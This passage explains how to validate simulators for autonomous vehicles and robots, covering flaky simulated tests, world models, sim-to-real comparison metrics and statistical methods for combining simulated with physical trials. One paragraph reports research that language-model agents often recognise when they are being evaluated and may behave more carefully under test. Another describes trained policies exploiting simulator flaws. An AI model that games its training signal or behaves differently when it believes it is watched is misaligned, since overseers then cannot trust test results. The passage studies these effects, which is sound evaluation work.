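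In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran each of 220 short scenarios ten times in the CARLA simulator, using a driving program called TransFuser++. In 96 scenarios (43.6%), the number of violations, such as collisions or red lights run, changed from one run to another, and 46 of those produced at least three different results. In some runs of one scenario, a car in the next lane pulled ahead before cutting in, and the tested car had a severe collision and could not continue. In other runs, the same car cut in from further back, and the tested car had a milder collision and finished the route.

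The 43.6% includes scenarios in which one collision became two, so the share that switched between pass and fail may be lower. The researchers also report that the similarity between two CARLA runs fell below 10% within 12 seconds. The runs may still have been very similar at each step, because the measure multiplies together the similarities of about 480 successive sensor readings and commands, and an average of 99.5% for each is enough to bring the product down to 10%.

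In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave varying results. Osikowicz and colleagues used a different driving program and different scenarios there, so the two figures do not directly compare the simulators. Still, the MetaDrive result shows that large variation is avoidable in at least some set-ups. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the runs began to differ within the first three sets of sensor readings. This suggests that the cause is in how CARLA sets up a scene, and fixing that might remove much of the variation.

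The cause is different in Apollo. Huai and colleagues found that its planning module always gives the same output for the same input, but the input depends on which messages have arrived from the other modules when the planner starts a calculation. If a new prediction about a nearby car arrives a few milliseconds late, the planner uses the previous one. The researchers repeated each of 658 simulated collision scenarios nine times. Each round reproduced between 86% and 91% of the collisions, but only 471 (72%) recurred in all nine. Li and colleagues found that all eight driving programs they tested varied between runs when accelerating, and seven varied when braking.

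This variation can mislead a developer who is trying to repair a fault. In another of Huai and colleagues' examples, the car avoided a collision in 16 of 20 runs. If a developer sees the crash, changes something irrelevant and runs the scenario again, there is an 80% chance that the change will appear to have worked. Ten runs in a row without a collision would still happen 11% of the time. To avoid this problem, Huai and colleagues record the messages between modules, reconstruct what the planner received and run the planner alone on those inputs. This reproduced the faulty plan for all 658 collisions. It is a good way to check a repair, but it does not show how often the fault will occur.

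*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were unstable and that the researchers left them out of their dataset. Removing unstable tests may be sensible when training a program to choose tests, but it is a bad idea when predicting a failure rate, because an unstable scenario may be one in which the car barely avoids a crash. It is better to repeat each scenario and record the share of runs that fail. Even this share partly reflects the order in which a computer happened to finish its tasks, and the real vehicle may not vary in the same way.

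### Models of operators and supervisors

Many autonomous systems still rely on people. Suppose the drone hovers after a missed landing until a remote supervisor approves another attempt, and its battery allows 30 seconds of hovering. A simple model of the supervisor consists of a distribution of response times and a probability of making the right choice.

The slowest responses matter more than the average response time. If response times follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve for their logarithms) with a median of 8 seconds, about 1.4% will exceed 30 seconds when the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.6, and about 7% when it is 0.9. A developer would need many observations to tell these distributions apart in the tail, but would usually have a few dozen volunteers in a laboratory.

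The volunteers also know that something is about to happen. A supervisor in service may watch uneventful landings for weeks before one goes wrong, and by then their attention has drifted. Supervisors may also stop checking the image after approving a thousand good landings, or start rejecting safe attempts after seeing a few bad ones. Engineers can test a motor on a bench and expect it to behave much the same way in the air, but they have no equivalent test for trust or boredom.

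Supervisors' delays also depend on one another. A model that draws each delay independently would not reproduce a queue like the one that stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco. For these reasons, the human model is often the weakest part of a simulator, even when a person makes the most important decision.

Connecting a human model to the rest of the simulator is itself difficult. Mittal and colleagues use the example of a vehicle simulator joined to a cognitive model of a driver. Software standards let the two exchange data, but the simulator and the model may use different concepts. For example, the vehicle simulator might output that a pedestrian is 20 metres away, when the driver model needs as input whether the driver has noticed the pedestrian.

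### Hand-built, reconstructed and generated scenes

In a traditional simulator, programmers write the physics and artists build the streets. Engineers can inspect each assumption and change one thing at a time, such as the friction of the pad. The scenes take a lot of work to build, though, and tend to be cleaner and more regular than real ones.

Neural reconstruction starts with recordings of a real place. One version, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a very large number of small, semi-transparent blobs. Software adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until images rendered from the recorded viewpoints match the original photographs, and can then render the scene from other viewpoints. The results look much more like real camera images, but only where the original camera had a good view. Waymo (2026) says that such reconstructions break down visually when the simulated route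 differs too much from the recorded one. This makes failures harder to simulate than successful landings, which stay close to the recorded approach. For example, a gust that pushes the drone three metres sideways may bring into view the side of a shed that the original camera did not record.

Waabi has published the most specific claim about the realism of a commercial driving simulator. The company recreates recorded drives in its neural simulator, lets the same software drive again, and compares the two paths. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, reports a score of 99.7%, calculated as

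realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Raquel Urtasun is Waabi's founder and chief executive, so this is the company's own measurement. She argues that comparing paths is better than comparing overall statistics, because a simulator could produce the right number of hard stops for the wrong reasons. She told TTNews that when a truck advances 30 metres, Waabi can predict where everything will be to within 10 centimetres. Each comparison lasts about 20 seconds. If the error grew in proportion to distance, the predicted position of a truck travelling at 30 metres per second would be off by about 2 metres at the end, roughly half the width of a motorway lane.

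An average can also mask rare, serious errors. If the simulator had an error of 0.2% on 999 of 1,000 drives and 100% on the other, where it missed a crash, its score would still be 99.7%. Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at Wayve, a British competitor, called 99.7% a strong result but told TTNews that its significance was unclear without technical details.

World models learn to generate the sensor data themselves, using recent images and the vehicle's actions to predict what the sensors will register next. Wayve's *GAIA-2* (2025) generates driving video for several cameras, and engineers can control the video by specifying features of the scene. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* replaces AlpaSim's usual renderer with a world model. Its developers had to alter the simulator's main loop because video models produce frames in groups. If all the frames in a group depend on commands given before the group began,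 the driving software's latest steering command will not affect the images until the next group, which adds a delay that the real car does not have.

Waymo's world model, announced in February 2026, builds on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. It generates both camera and lidar data, and engineers can ask in words for snow, a flood or an elephant in the road. Waymo says the model can simulate situations its cars have never encountered. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind applied the same idea to robots in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, using the company's Veo video generator to evaluate robot-control software.

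There is little published evidence that these models are realistic enough to predict failures. Waymo calls its simulations "hyper-realistic", but its announcement gave no benchmark results or independent evaluations, as The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* pointed out. Wayve says that early studies with GAIA-3, the successor to GAIA-2, closely mirror real driving results and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests has fallen fivefold, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The lower rejection rate saves work but does not show how well the remaining tests predict a crash. Wayve and the University of Warwick are still studying whether world models are suitable for formal safety evaluation, through a government-funded project called DriveSafeSim, EVMagz reports.

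A learned simulator is hardest to check in rare situations, which are the ones developers most want to simulate. To test a generated scene, they need a recording of a similar real one, and most recordings, like the training data, show ordinary driving. Waymo can compare thousands of generated lane changes with real ones, but it probably has no lidar recording of an elephant on a city street, so nobody can check how closely the generated elephant matches what the sensor would register.

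A world model also has little evidence about what follows unusual actions, because recordings of competent drivers contain few examples of cars mounting the pavement or braking far too late. It may generate a plausible video in which the car avoids a collision because cars in the training data usually did. A hand-built simulator can also be wrong in such cases, but an engineer can at least inspect its equations to see which assumption failed. Waymo acknowledges that stable quality also becomes harder to maintain as a simulation gets longer.

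### Systems that adapt to the test

The system under test can also introduce error into the prediction. Developers often train a policy, the learned part that chooses actions, in simulation. Training strengthens whatever earns a high score, including behaviour that works only because of a simulator's mistakes. If the simulated landing pad absorbs any impact, a drone may learn to drop the last half metre, because this leaves less time for a gust to move it. It will then land well in that simulator but break its legs on real concrete. Testing in the simulator used for training cannot reveal the problem, because the simulated pad has the same fault in training and testing.

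Something similar can happen without any training. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of the landing software that are equally good in reality, but the simulator's errors raise some versions' scores and lower others'. If those errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the version with the best simulated score will on average look better than it is by about 1.9 standard deviations of the error. Developers who pick every release by its simulated score therefore tend to pick versions whose scores are too high. A second simulator, kept out of both training and selection, can reveal some of this if it does not share the first one's errors. If both simulate a perfectly clean lens, their agreement is little evidence of how well the software will land with a dirty one.

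An agent built on a large language model, which learns from text and can plan actions in words, may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Both did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats. Later models may be better at recognising tests. The study did not measure whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, but if an agent is more careful when it notices unrealistic details, its simulated failure rate will be too low however many times the developer runs the test.

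## Measuring the gap between simulation and reality

A simulator's errors can add up or cancel out, so listing its faults does not show how wrong its predictions are. The developer has to compare those predictions with physical trials, and this validation works best when the developer plans it as an experiment.

### Planning the comparison

The developer first chooses the outcome the simulator must predict. For the invented delivery drone, this is whether it lands on its pad. The same rule must define a successful landing in simulation and in reality. If the simulator checks only the position of the drone's centre, but a person watching the real drone rejects any landing with a leg over the edge, identical landings will sometimes get different results.

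The developer also needs to decide in advance how large an error is acceptable, because it is tempting to accept whatever error turns up. The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) recommends a nine-step process. Testers start with the simulator's intended use, then choose what to measure and identify the conditions that might affect it. Before the final comparison, they also set the acceptable error and estimate how many trials they need.

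The comparison uses paired trials. The team measures the wind, light, battery charge and starting position during a real landing, then runs the same version of the software under the same conditions in the simulator. Stadler, Montanari and colleagues did something similar for cars in *A Credibility Assessment Approach for Scenario-Based Virtual Testing of Automated Driving Functions* (2022). They used measurements from real drives to recreate the same surroundings in simulation, then scored how similarly the real and virtual cars behaved.

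Ordinary deliveries would supply some of these pairs too slowly. Severe gusts affect 0.5% of flights, so the developer would need about 40,000 deliveries to collect 200 landings in them and has to seek out bad weather instead. In calm air, the simulated failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 200 real landings would probably all succeed even if the true rate were several times higher. The developer can learn more by comparing how far from the centre the drone touches down in simulated and real landings, because that distance varies from one landing to the next.

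The team also needs to repeat some real landings to measure how much the results vary before attributing a mismatch between a real landing and its simulated copy to the simulator. Because gusts differ, a drone that lands safely may miss the pad five minutes later in the same average wind. This variation causes part of any mismatch.

### Counting the disagreements

Suppose the developer flies 200 landings in severe gusts and simulates each of them.

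| | Real drone fails | Real drone lands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone fails | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Simulated drone lands | 4 | 178 | 182 |
| Total | 16 | 184 | 200 |

The simulated failure rate of 9% is close to the real rate of 8%, even though the simulator missed 4 of the 16 real failures and 6 of the 18 failures it predicted did not happen. A landing that succeeds in simulation but fails in reality creates *false confidence*, because the developer would have judged it safe. If a landing fails only in simulation, it is a *false alarm*, which can lead engineers to look for a fault the drone does not have.

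The overall rates are close because the six false alarms roughly offset the four missed failures. That balance may not hold in a town with different conditions. A much worse simulator could also produce the same totals. If only 2 failures had coincided, with 16 in simulation alone and 14 in reality alone, the rates would still have been 9% and 8%, but the simulator would have missed 14 of the 16 real failures. The share of pairs that agree can mislead too. It is 95% in the table, but a prediction that every landing would succeed would have been right 92% of the time.

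Even 200 landings leave a lot of uncertainty about missed failures. With only 16 real failures, a 95% confidence interval for the share that the simulator misses runs from about 7% to 52%. The comparison of overall rates is more precise. The difference is 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from about −2 to +4. If the developer had compared 200 real landings with 200 unrelated simulated ones and found the same two rates, the interval would have been about −4.5 to +6.5, and narrowing it to match would have taken roughly three times as many landings of each kind. (The pairs can also be used to correct the predicted rate, which is a separate calculation.)

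A developer willing to accept an error of up to 5 points could therefore use this simulator to predict the failure rate in severe gusts, but one who needed an error below 2 points would have to fly more landings. A statistical test that finds no significant difference is not enough to justify accepting a simulator, because a small set of trials can easily miss a large difference. For example, a drone that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance of completing 20 landings without a failure. The Department of Defense describes such tests as a guide to the decision, which also requires judging whether a difference matters in practice.

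*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) measured how often simulated failures recurred on a test track. The researchers built a detailed virtual copy of part of a California test site and simulated a car turning right as a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. Their software varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the hesitation lasted. They then staged selected cases with a real car and a pedestrian dummy. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and the car hit the dummy at least once. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. The corresponding figures for the drone are 67% and 98%.

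The share of real failures that the simulator missed depends on how common each kind of case is, as well as on these percentages. If far more cases look safe in simulation than unsafe, the simulator can be right about a high percentage of the safe-looking cases and still miss most of the failures. Suppose 10 of 1,000 crossings were unsafe in simulation. At Fremont and colleagues' rates, about 6 of those 10 would be unsafe in reality, along with about 66 of the 990 that looked safe, so the simulator would have missed more than 90% of the unsafe crossings. The true share could be much lower, since ordinary crossings may be easier than the ones the researchers chose to stage.

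### Tuning data and validation data

Developers usually adjust a simulator until it reproduces some real trials. This calibration is useful, but developers cannot then use the same trials to test how well the simulator predicts new ones. With enough adjustable settings, a simulator can match almost any set of landings, sometimes for the wrong reasons. Suppose the real drone drifts further than the simulated one because air swirls around a wall near the landing pad. Increasing the simulated drone's air resistance might make the two match at that pad, but the simulated drone would then drift too far in the open.

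Lambertenghi's experiments with a small indoor car may illustrate the risk of validating a simulator on the same manoeuvres used to calibrate it. The simulated car's turning radius was 0.16 metres too small on right turns, where the real radius was 1.14 metres, and 0.81 metres too small on left turns, where the real radius was 1.79 metres. The paper suggests that the calibration probably used right turns. If so, validating only on right turns would have missed the larger error.

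The usual safeguard is to set some trials aside before tuning begins. Choosing them at random may not be enough, because landings at one pad on one afternoon have much the same wind, so a random split would put near-copies in both sets. Holding back whole days and whole pads is better. The team also has to avoid checking the reserved trials after every adjustment, since each check makes them a little more like tuning data. The Department of Defense's nine steps include repeated rounds of testing and improving the model, so a developer who follows them needs fresh trials for the final comparison. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that validation data should be separate from the data used to train the driving software.

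A good match between simulation and reality can show less when the simulator was calibrated on the same tests. In *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving*, Fei, Andersson and Tingberg (2024) compared Volvo Cars' simulator with a real car on a track in three scenarios: the car approached a stationary target at 70 km/h, a vehicle cut in front of it, or the vehicle ahead changed lanes to reveal a stationary target. The simulator used idealised sensors, which report the objects in view without imitating how a real camera or radar would detect them. The researchers adjusted the range of these sensors to match the real car's performance in the same track tests. They argue, reasonably, that this does not affect how the car responds once it has detected the target. The results are therefore evidence about how the car brakes, but not about whether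 it would detect the target in time.

### Signals, paths, verdicts and distributions

Developers can compare simulation with reality at several levels. For sensor signals, they can check whether perception software finds the same objects in real and simulated images, or calculate how alike the images are. One common measure, structural similarity, compares patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical images.

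At the next level, they compare how the vehicle moves. Fei and colleagues used two measures for this. Correlation shows whether two signals rise and fall together, but not whether they are the same size. If a simulated car always braked exactly half as hard as the real one, the correlation would be a perfect 1. They therefore also calculated a relative error,

relative error = √Σ(*m*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ)² / √Σ*m*ᵢ²

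where *m*ᵢ is a measurement from the track and *g*ᵢ is the simulated value at the same moment. For the car that brakes half as hard, this error would be 50%. The paper rates errors below 10% as excellent and errors above 30% as poor.

The simulated and real speeds had a correlation of 0.99 in every run, with relative errors of about 2% to 9%. Other signals matched less well. In one run of the lane-change scenario, the error was 9% for speed but 44% for the distance to the target and 37% for acceleration. The researchers say that two runs of this scenario went poorly on the track, which may explain the larger errors. But a developer who had checked only speed would have missed these errors, including the one in distance, which determines whether the car hits the target.

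Pass-or-fail verdicts can differ between simulation and reality even when the movement matches closely, as happened with Lambertenghi's small car. The researchers tested two driving programs on it. One was an end-to-end network that turned camera images directly into driving commands, and the other was a modular program that detected obstacles with a lidar-type depth sensor and then planned a path. Both ran on an easy course, a hard course with obstacles on and just after a bend, and a course in an unfamiliar room. The table gives the number of runs in which the car collided or left its lane.

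| Program and course | Real car | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
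| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

In software-in-the-loop tests, the end-to-end program failed 5 of 13 runs, compared with 3 of 13 for the real car. The simulated and real cars never failed on the same course, although their failure totals were fairly close.

Given the same commands, the car's path in the vehicle-in-the-loop tests usually differed from its path in the real-world tests by a centimetre or less, because both used a real car. But the camera images in the vehicle-in-the-loop tests came from the simulator, and the end-to-end program failed all five runs on the hard course, which it had completed every time with real images. In scenes with obstacles, the structural similarity between simulated and real images was only 0.21.

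Mixed reality, which added virtual objects to real camera images, raised the similarity to 0.93 and matched the number of real failures on every course. This result is encouraging, but each cell in the table covers only three to eight runs. If a car fails 4 of 8 runs, its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. Even though the failure counts matched, the modular program's mixed-reality and real paths on the hard course differed by 0.84 metres, on a track only about 4 metres across. Some of that difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

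The paper measured these differences as Fréchet distances. The Fréchet distance between two paths is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path while a dog walks the other, if neither turns back. Unlike the distance between the paths' average positions, it reflects the order in which the car reached each point.

Similar images do not guarantee similar behaviour either. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that real and synthetic images can look alike but produce different responses inside a neural network. They describe how an error in the simulation may change the system's behaviour, which may then change the test result. Each step needs its own evidence, because more realistic images may make no difference to how a car drives, while a tiny delay can turn a pass into a collision if the car was already close to braking too late.

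Few published studies collect enough kinds of evidence to follow this chain. In their review of 235 studies, chosen from 4,195 publications, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 132 directly compared simulated results with matching real ones. They sorted the measures into families:

| What the studies measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor signals or perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour or path | 96 |
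| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies used more than one of these families, and three used all four. The researchers could not determine how many studies traced an error through to the verdict, since using several families does not prove that a study did so. Their review also covered only peer-reviewed work, so companies may have made better comparisons without publishing them. The researchers recommend that future benchmarks publish the full pass-or-fail table for paired runs and separate routine cases from those near the pass-fail boundary. Without that separation, many easy cases can make a simulator look reliable.

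### Comparing whole distributions

A developer can also compare the spread of outcomes over many runs. The *area validation metric* does this by measuring the area between two cumulative curves:

area = ∫ |*F*ₛ(*x*) − *F*ᵣ(*x*)| d*x*

For the drone, *F*ₛ(*x*) is the share of simulated landings that touch down within a distance *x* of the pad's centre, and *F*ᵣ(*x*) is the same share for real landings. The area between the two curves has the same unit as *x*, so if every simulated landing is 5 centimetres closer to the centre than the real one, the metric is 5 centimetres. The metric does not require paired trials, so it is convenient when real conditions are hard to reproduce.

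The metric can also give a good score to a simulator that misses every failure. Suppose the pad has a radius of 1 metre, and 1% of real landings are 2 metres from the centre. If the simulator puts those landings at 0.5 metres and gets all the others right, the metric is only 1.5 centimetres. The simulator with the constant 5-centimetre error scores worse, even though it might get nearly every verdict right. A developer who wants to predict failures therefore has to examine the tail of the distribution separately.

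In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a way to estimate how a simulator's error varies with conditions. Their model is

*z*(*x*) = *ρη*(*x*, *θ*) + *δ*(*x*) + *ε*

Here *z*(*x*) is the real outcome measured in conditions *x*, and *η*(*x*, *θ*) is the simulator's prediction with its adjustable settings at *θ*. The factor *ρ* scales the prediction, and *ε* is random measurement error. The *model discrepancy*, *δ*(*x*), is the error that would remain even with the best settings. Suppose *ρ* is 1, and the drone drifts 55 centimetres on average beside a wall when the simulator predicts 40. The discrepancy there is 15 centimetres, but it may be zero in the open.

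Nobody can measure the discrepancy in every condition, so Kennedy and O'Hagan assumed that it varies smoothly. They represented it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates values between measurements, with greater uncertainty farther from them. Smoothness is a better assumption for drift in the wind than for decision software, where crossing a threshold can change the outcome abruptly.

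It can also be hard to separate *δ* from *θ*. In the earlier example, either greater air resistance or swirling air beside the wall could explain the extra drift. Flying more landings at the same wall would not show which was responsible, but measuring the drone's air resistance in a wind tunnel would help. If the developer attributes the drift to the wrong cause, the model may still fit every landing at that wall but give wrong predictions elsewhere.

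### Beyond the tested conditions

After the comparison, the developer states the simulator's domain of validity. For the drone, this might be daytime landings on dry pads in gusts of 10 to 15 metres per second. The domain has to specify combinations of conditions as well as a range for each one. If the team tested strong gusts by day and light winds at dusk, it has no evidence about strong gusts at dusk. Five conditions with two levels each make 32 combinations, so 200 landings spread evenly would provide about six per combination.

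Developers therefore often need to extrapolate. Extrapolation is easiest to justify when a well-established physical law governs the outcome. The force of the wind on the drone grows roughly with the square of the wind speed. Suppose the drone needs 60% of its available sideways thrust to hold its position in a wind of 15 metres per second. At 18 metres per second it would need about 86%, and the developer has good reason to trust a prediction of the force even if nobody has flown in that wind. At 20 metres per second it would need 107%, so it could no longer hold its position. The law still applies, but the landing now depends on how the software responds when full thrust is not enough, and the tests in weaker winds never put it in that situation. Physical laws are also little help in predicting how learned software will respond to unfamiliar inputs, such as images of the pad at dusk.

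Another way to extrapolate is to validate the parts of a simulator separately. The developer might check the gust model against wind measurements, the camera model against photographs and the rotor model on a test stand, then combine the models to predict the outcome of landings too dangerous to fly. This can work if the tests cover every input that each part will receive from the others and the developer also checks the timing and connections between parts. A camera model that matches photographs taken from a steady mount may be wrong when the camera shakes in a severe gust. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that timing, feedback and errors that occur together can make the whole simulator inaccurate even when its components match reality.

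When the researchers gave Lambertenghi's modular program the true positions of the obstacles, both the real and simulated cars completed all eight runs on the hard course, and their paths differed by only 0.25 metres. The simulation of planning and movement was therefore accurate enough for that course. But when the program had to detect the obstacles itself, the real car failed half its runs and the simulated car failed none. Testing planning and movement separately helped locate the problem in perception, but it could not validate the complete system.

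The Department of Defense suggests using statistical models to extend test results to conditions where live testing is impossible, with experts judging how far to trust them. This is reasonable for wind and rotors, since experts can draw on experience with other aircraft, but they have less relevant experience for predicting how a new neural network will respond to an unfamiliar scene. A statistical model can give an uncertainty range for its prediction, but far from the tested conditions that range depends mostly on the model's assumptions.

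Updating a simulator can also change its domain of validity. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that an update may improve agreement with reality in some conditions while changing it in others. If the drone's developer replaced the camera model, for example, old measurements of how the rotors respond to gusts might still be useful, but the developer would need new paired landings in low sun and at dusk.

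## Combining simulated and physical trials in one estimate

A developer can use paired trials to measure a simulator's error and also to combine a few physical trials with many simulated ones in a single estimate. That estimate can be more precise than one from the physical trials alone, even if the simulator is biased.

In the invented example, the delivery drone failed on 16 of 200 real landings in severe gusts, a failure rate of 8% with a 95% interval of about ±3.8 percentage points. Suppose the developer simulates another 20,000 landings in severe gusts, and 9% fail. Treating these runs as real landings would give an interval of only ±0.4 points, but that interval would describe the simulated drone. The developer needs a way to use the extra runs without assuming that the simulated and real drones fail equally often.

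### Control variates

The 8% estimate is uncertain partly because of luck. The 200 real landings may have met slightly gentler gusts than usual, in which case 8% is too low. The developer can detect some of this luck, having simulated the same 200 landings. If the simulated drone failed on 9% of them but on 10% of the 20,000 extra landings, the 200 were probably a little easier than average, and the developer should raise the estimate.

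The method of *control variates* does this with a formula. Let *y* be the share of paired landings on which the real drone failed, *s* the share on which the simulated drone failed, and *S* the share of extra simulated landings that failed. The estimate of the real failure rate is

*y* − *β*(*s* − *S*)

where *β* is a weight. The simulator's bias affects *s* and *S* equally on average, so it cancels out. For any *β* that the developer fixes in advance, the estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is.

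The best weight is the one that gives the smallest variance. Count a failure as 1 and a success as 0. Let *σ*² be the variance of one real outcome, *τ*² the variance of one simulated outcome, and *c* the covariance between the two outcomes in a pair. With *n* pairs and *k* extra runs, all independent of one another, the variance of the estimate is

(*σ*² − 2*βc* + *β*²*τ*²)/*n* + *β*²*τ*²/*k*

The first term comes from the pairs and the second from the extra runs. Their sum is smallest when

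*β* = (*k*/(*n* + *k*)) × *c*/*τ*²

Substituting this weight, and writing *ρ* for the correlation *c*/(*στ*), gives

variance = (*σ*²/*n*)(1 − *ρ*²*k*/(*n* + *k*))

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives this result for tests of autonomous systems. The physical trials alone would give a variance of *σ*²/*n*, so the second bracket is the fraction of that variance that remains when the simulated trials are included.

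For the drone, *σ*² is 0.0736 and *τ*² is 0.0819. The physical and simulated drones failed together on 12 of the 200 landings, so *c* is 12/200 − 0.08 × 0.09, or 0.0528. The correlation is therefore about 0.68 and the best weight about 0.64. If 9% of the extra runs fail, the estimate stays at 8%, and if 10% fail, it rises to about 8.6%. Either way, the variance is about 54% of what the 200 physical landings would give alone, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 370 physical landings. The table shows how this depends on the correlation.

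| Correlation between real and simulated outcomes | Physical landings that the 200 pairs are worth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | ±3.8 points |
| 0.3 | 220 | ±3.6 points |
| 0.5 | 270 | ±3.3 points |
| 0.68 (the drone) | 370 | ±2.8 points |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | ±1.7 points |
| 0.95 | 1,900 | ±1.2 points |

A moderate correlation helps only a little, because the formula squares it. Extra runs also soon add little. The pairs would be worth about 345 landings with 2,000 extra runs, 369 with 20,000 and 372 with an unlimited number. To do better, the developer has to improve the simulator or fly more landings.

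A simulator can be useful here even if it predicts the wrong failure rate. One that missed half of the real failures but raised no false alarms would predict half the true rate, but its correlation would be about 0.69, so it would be as useful as the drone's own simulator.

The correlation is uncertain when there are few failures. If 10 failures had coincided instead of 12, the correlation would have been 0.55 and the pairs would have been equivalent to about 290 landings. If 14 had coincided, the pairs would have been equivalent to about 570.

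In the full prediction, severe gusts now account for 40 failures per 100,000 flights instead of 45, with a margin of about 14 either way. The margin would have been 19 with the physical landings alone. Neither margin includes the uncertainty about how often severe gusts occur.

### Prediction-powered inference

In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed a closely related method, *prediction-powered inference*, for studies in which a computer model can label far more data than people can. In one application, astronomers had a few galaxies that people had classified by eye and many more that only a vision model had classified. For a simulator, the method takes the average of the extra simulated runs and adds the average error in the pairs:

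*S* + (*y* − *s*)

For the drone, this is 9% − 1% = 8%. The formula is the control-variate estimate with *β* set to 1. It is easier to explain to a regulator, but a weight of 1 is too large for this simulator. The interval is about ±3.1 points, and the 200 landings give as much precision as about 290 physical landings alone, instead of 370.

With a weight of 1, the method can also give a worse estimate than the physical trials alone. It gives a better one only if the difference between real and simulated outcomes varies less than the real outcomes do. When real and simulated outcomes vary by similar amounts, this requires a correlation between them above about 0.5.

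A later version called PPI++ estimates the best weight from the data, which makes it a form of control variates. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPI++ improves on intervals from the real data alone only when there is enough real data, although its developers wrote that it always would. The same pairs have to supply both the estimate and the weight, and an error in the weight adds variance. If the outcomes are normally distributed and the number of extra runs is unlimited, PPI++ helps only when the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.07 for 200 pairs and 0.24 for 20. The exact threshold for the drone would differ, because landings that either succeed or fail aren't normally distributed.

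Mani and colleagues also found that using the same pairs to choose the weight and calculate the interval tends to make the interval too narrow. A developer can avoid this by splitting the pairs in half, using the other half to choose each half's weight, and averaging the two estimates. Splitting the pairs raises the threshold to about 0.10 for 200 pairs.

Both methods assume that the paired and extra landings are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as the service whose failure rate the developer wants to estimate. They also assume that the developer simulates both groups in the same way, but not that the simulator is accurate.

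### Results with cars and robots

The largest gain in *Sim2Val* came from driving logs. The researchers reconstructed real drives in a neural simulator, had the same driving software drive them again, and measured how close the car came to another vehicle and how far it strayed from the centre of its lane. At intersections they had 138 pairs of real and simulated drives, plus 781 extra simulated drives. For the closest distance, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and the pairs and extra runs together gave an average as precise as 807 real drives would have given. Even a perfect simulator could not have raised that number above 919, the total number of pairs and extra runs.

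However, these were averages over recorded drives, not collision rates. How close a car comes to another vehicle probably depends largely on that vehicle's position in the recording, which the reconstruction copies. The high correlation is therefore weak evidence that the simulator could predict which drives would end in a crash.

The same paper reports a case with almost no gain. The researchers tested how accurately a four-legged robot followed speed commands, using 200 pairs and 400 extra simulated runs. The correlation was only 0.07, and the variance fell by less than 1%. At about that correlation, estimating the weight cancels the benefit.

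They then used some of the pairs to train a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. With 50 training pairs, the correlation rose to 0.62 and the variance fell by about 6%. The paper claims that matching its best result would have taken 38% more real tests, but a 6% reduction in variance is equivalent to only about 6% more. The 38% figure seems to come from comparing 200 real tests with the 145 pairs needed for the final estimate, without counting the 50 pairs used for training. If those are counted, the method saves about five tests.

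Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm. Their method, SureSim, produces intervals that are valid for any number of trials if each score lies within known limits. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, made a 3D model of each from a photograph, and copied the robot, cameras and table into a simulator. The robot had to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere, and they scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with credit for partial success.

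| Control software and starting positions | Correlation in 60 pairs | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object, five positions | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Fine-tuned on seven objects, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Fine-tuned on seven objects, three positions | About −0.05 | None |

In the first case, 700 extra simulated objects narrowed the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. These objects came from other 3D libraries, and the researchers removed those unlike anything in the real set. The guarantee holds only to the extent that the remaining objects resemble the real ones.

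The last two rows differ only in whether they include a fourth starting position, which was hard for both the real and the simulated robot. The simulator apparently helped mainly by identifying that position as hard, since it could not predict which attempts from the other three positions would fail. Similarly, if the drone's developer pooled landings in all winds, the correlation might look high simply because the real and simulated drones both fail more often in severe gusts. That correlation would add little to an estimate that already treats each kind of wind separately.

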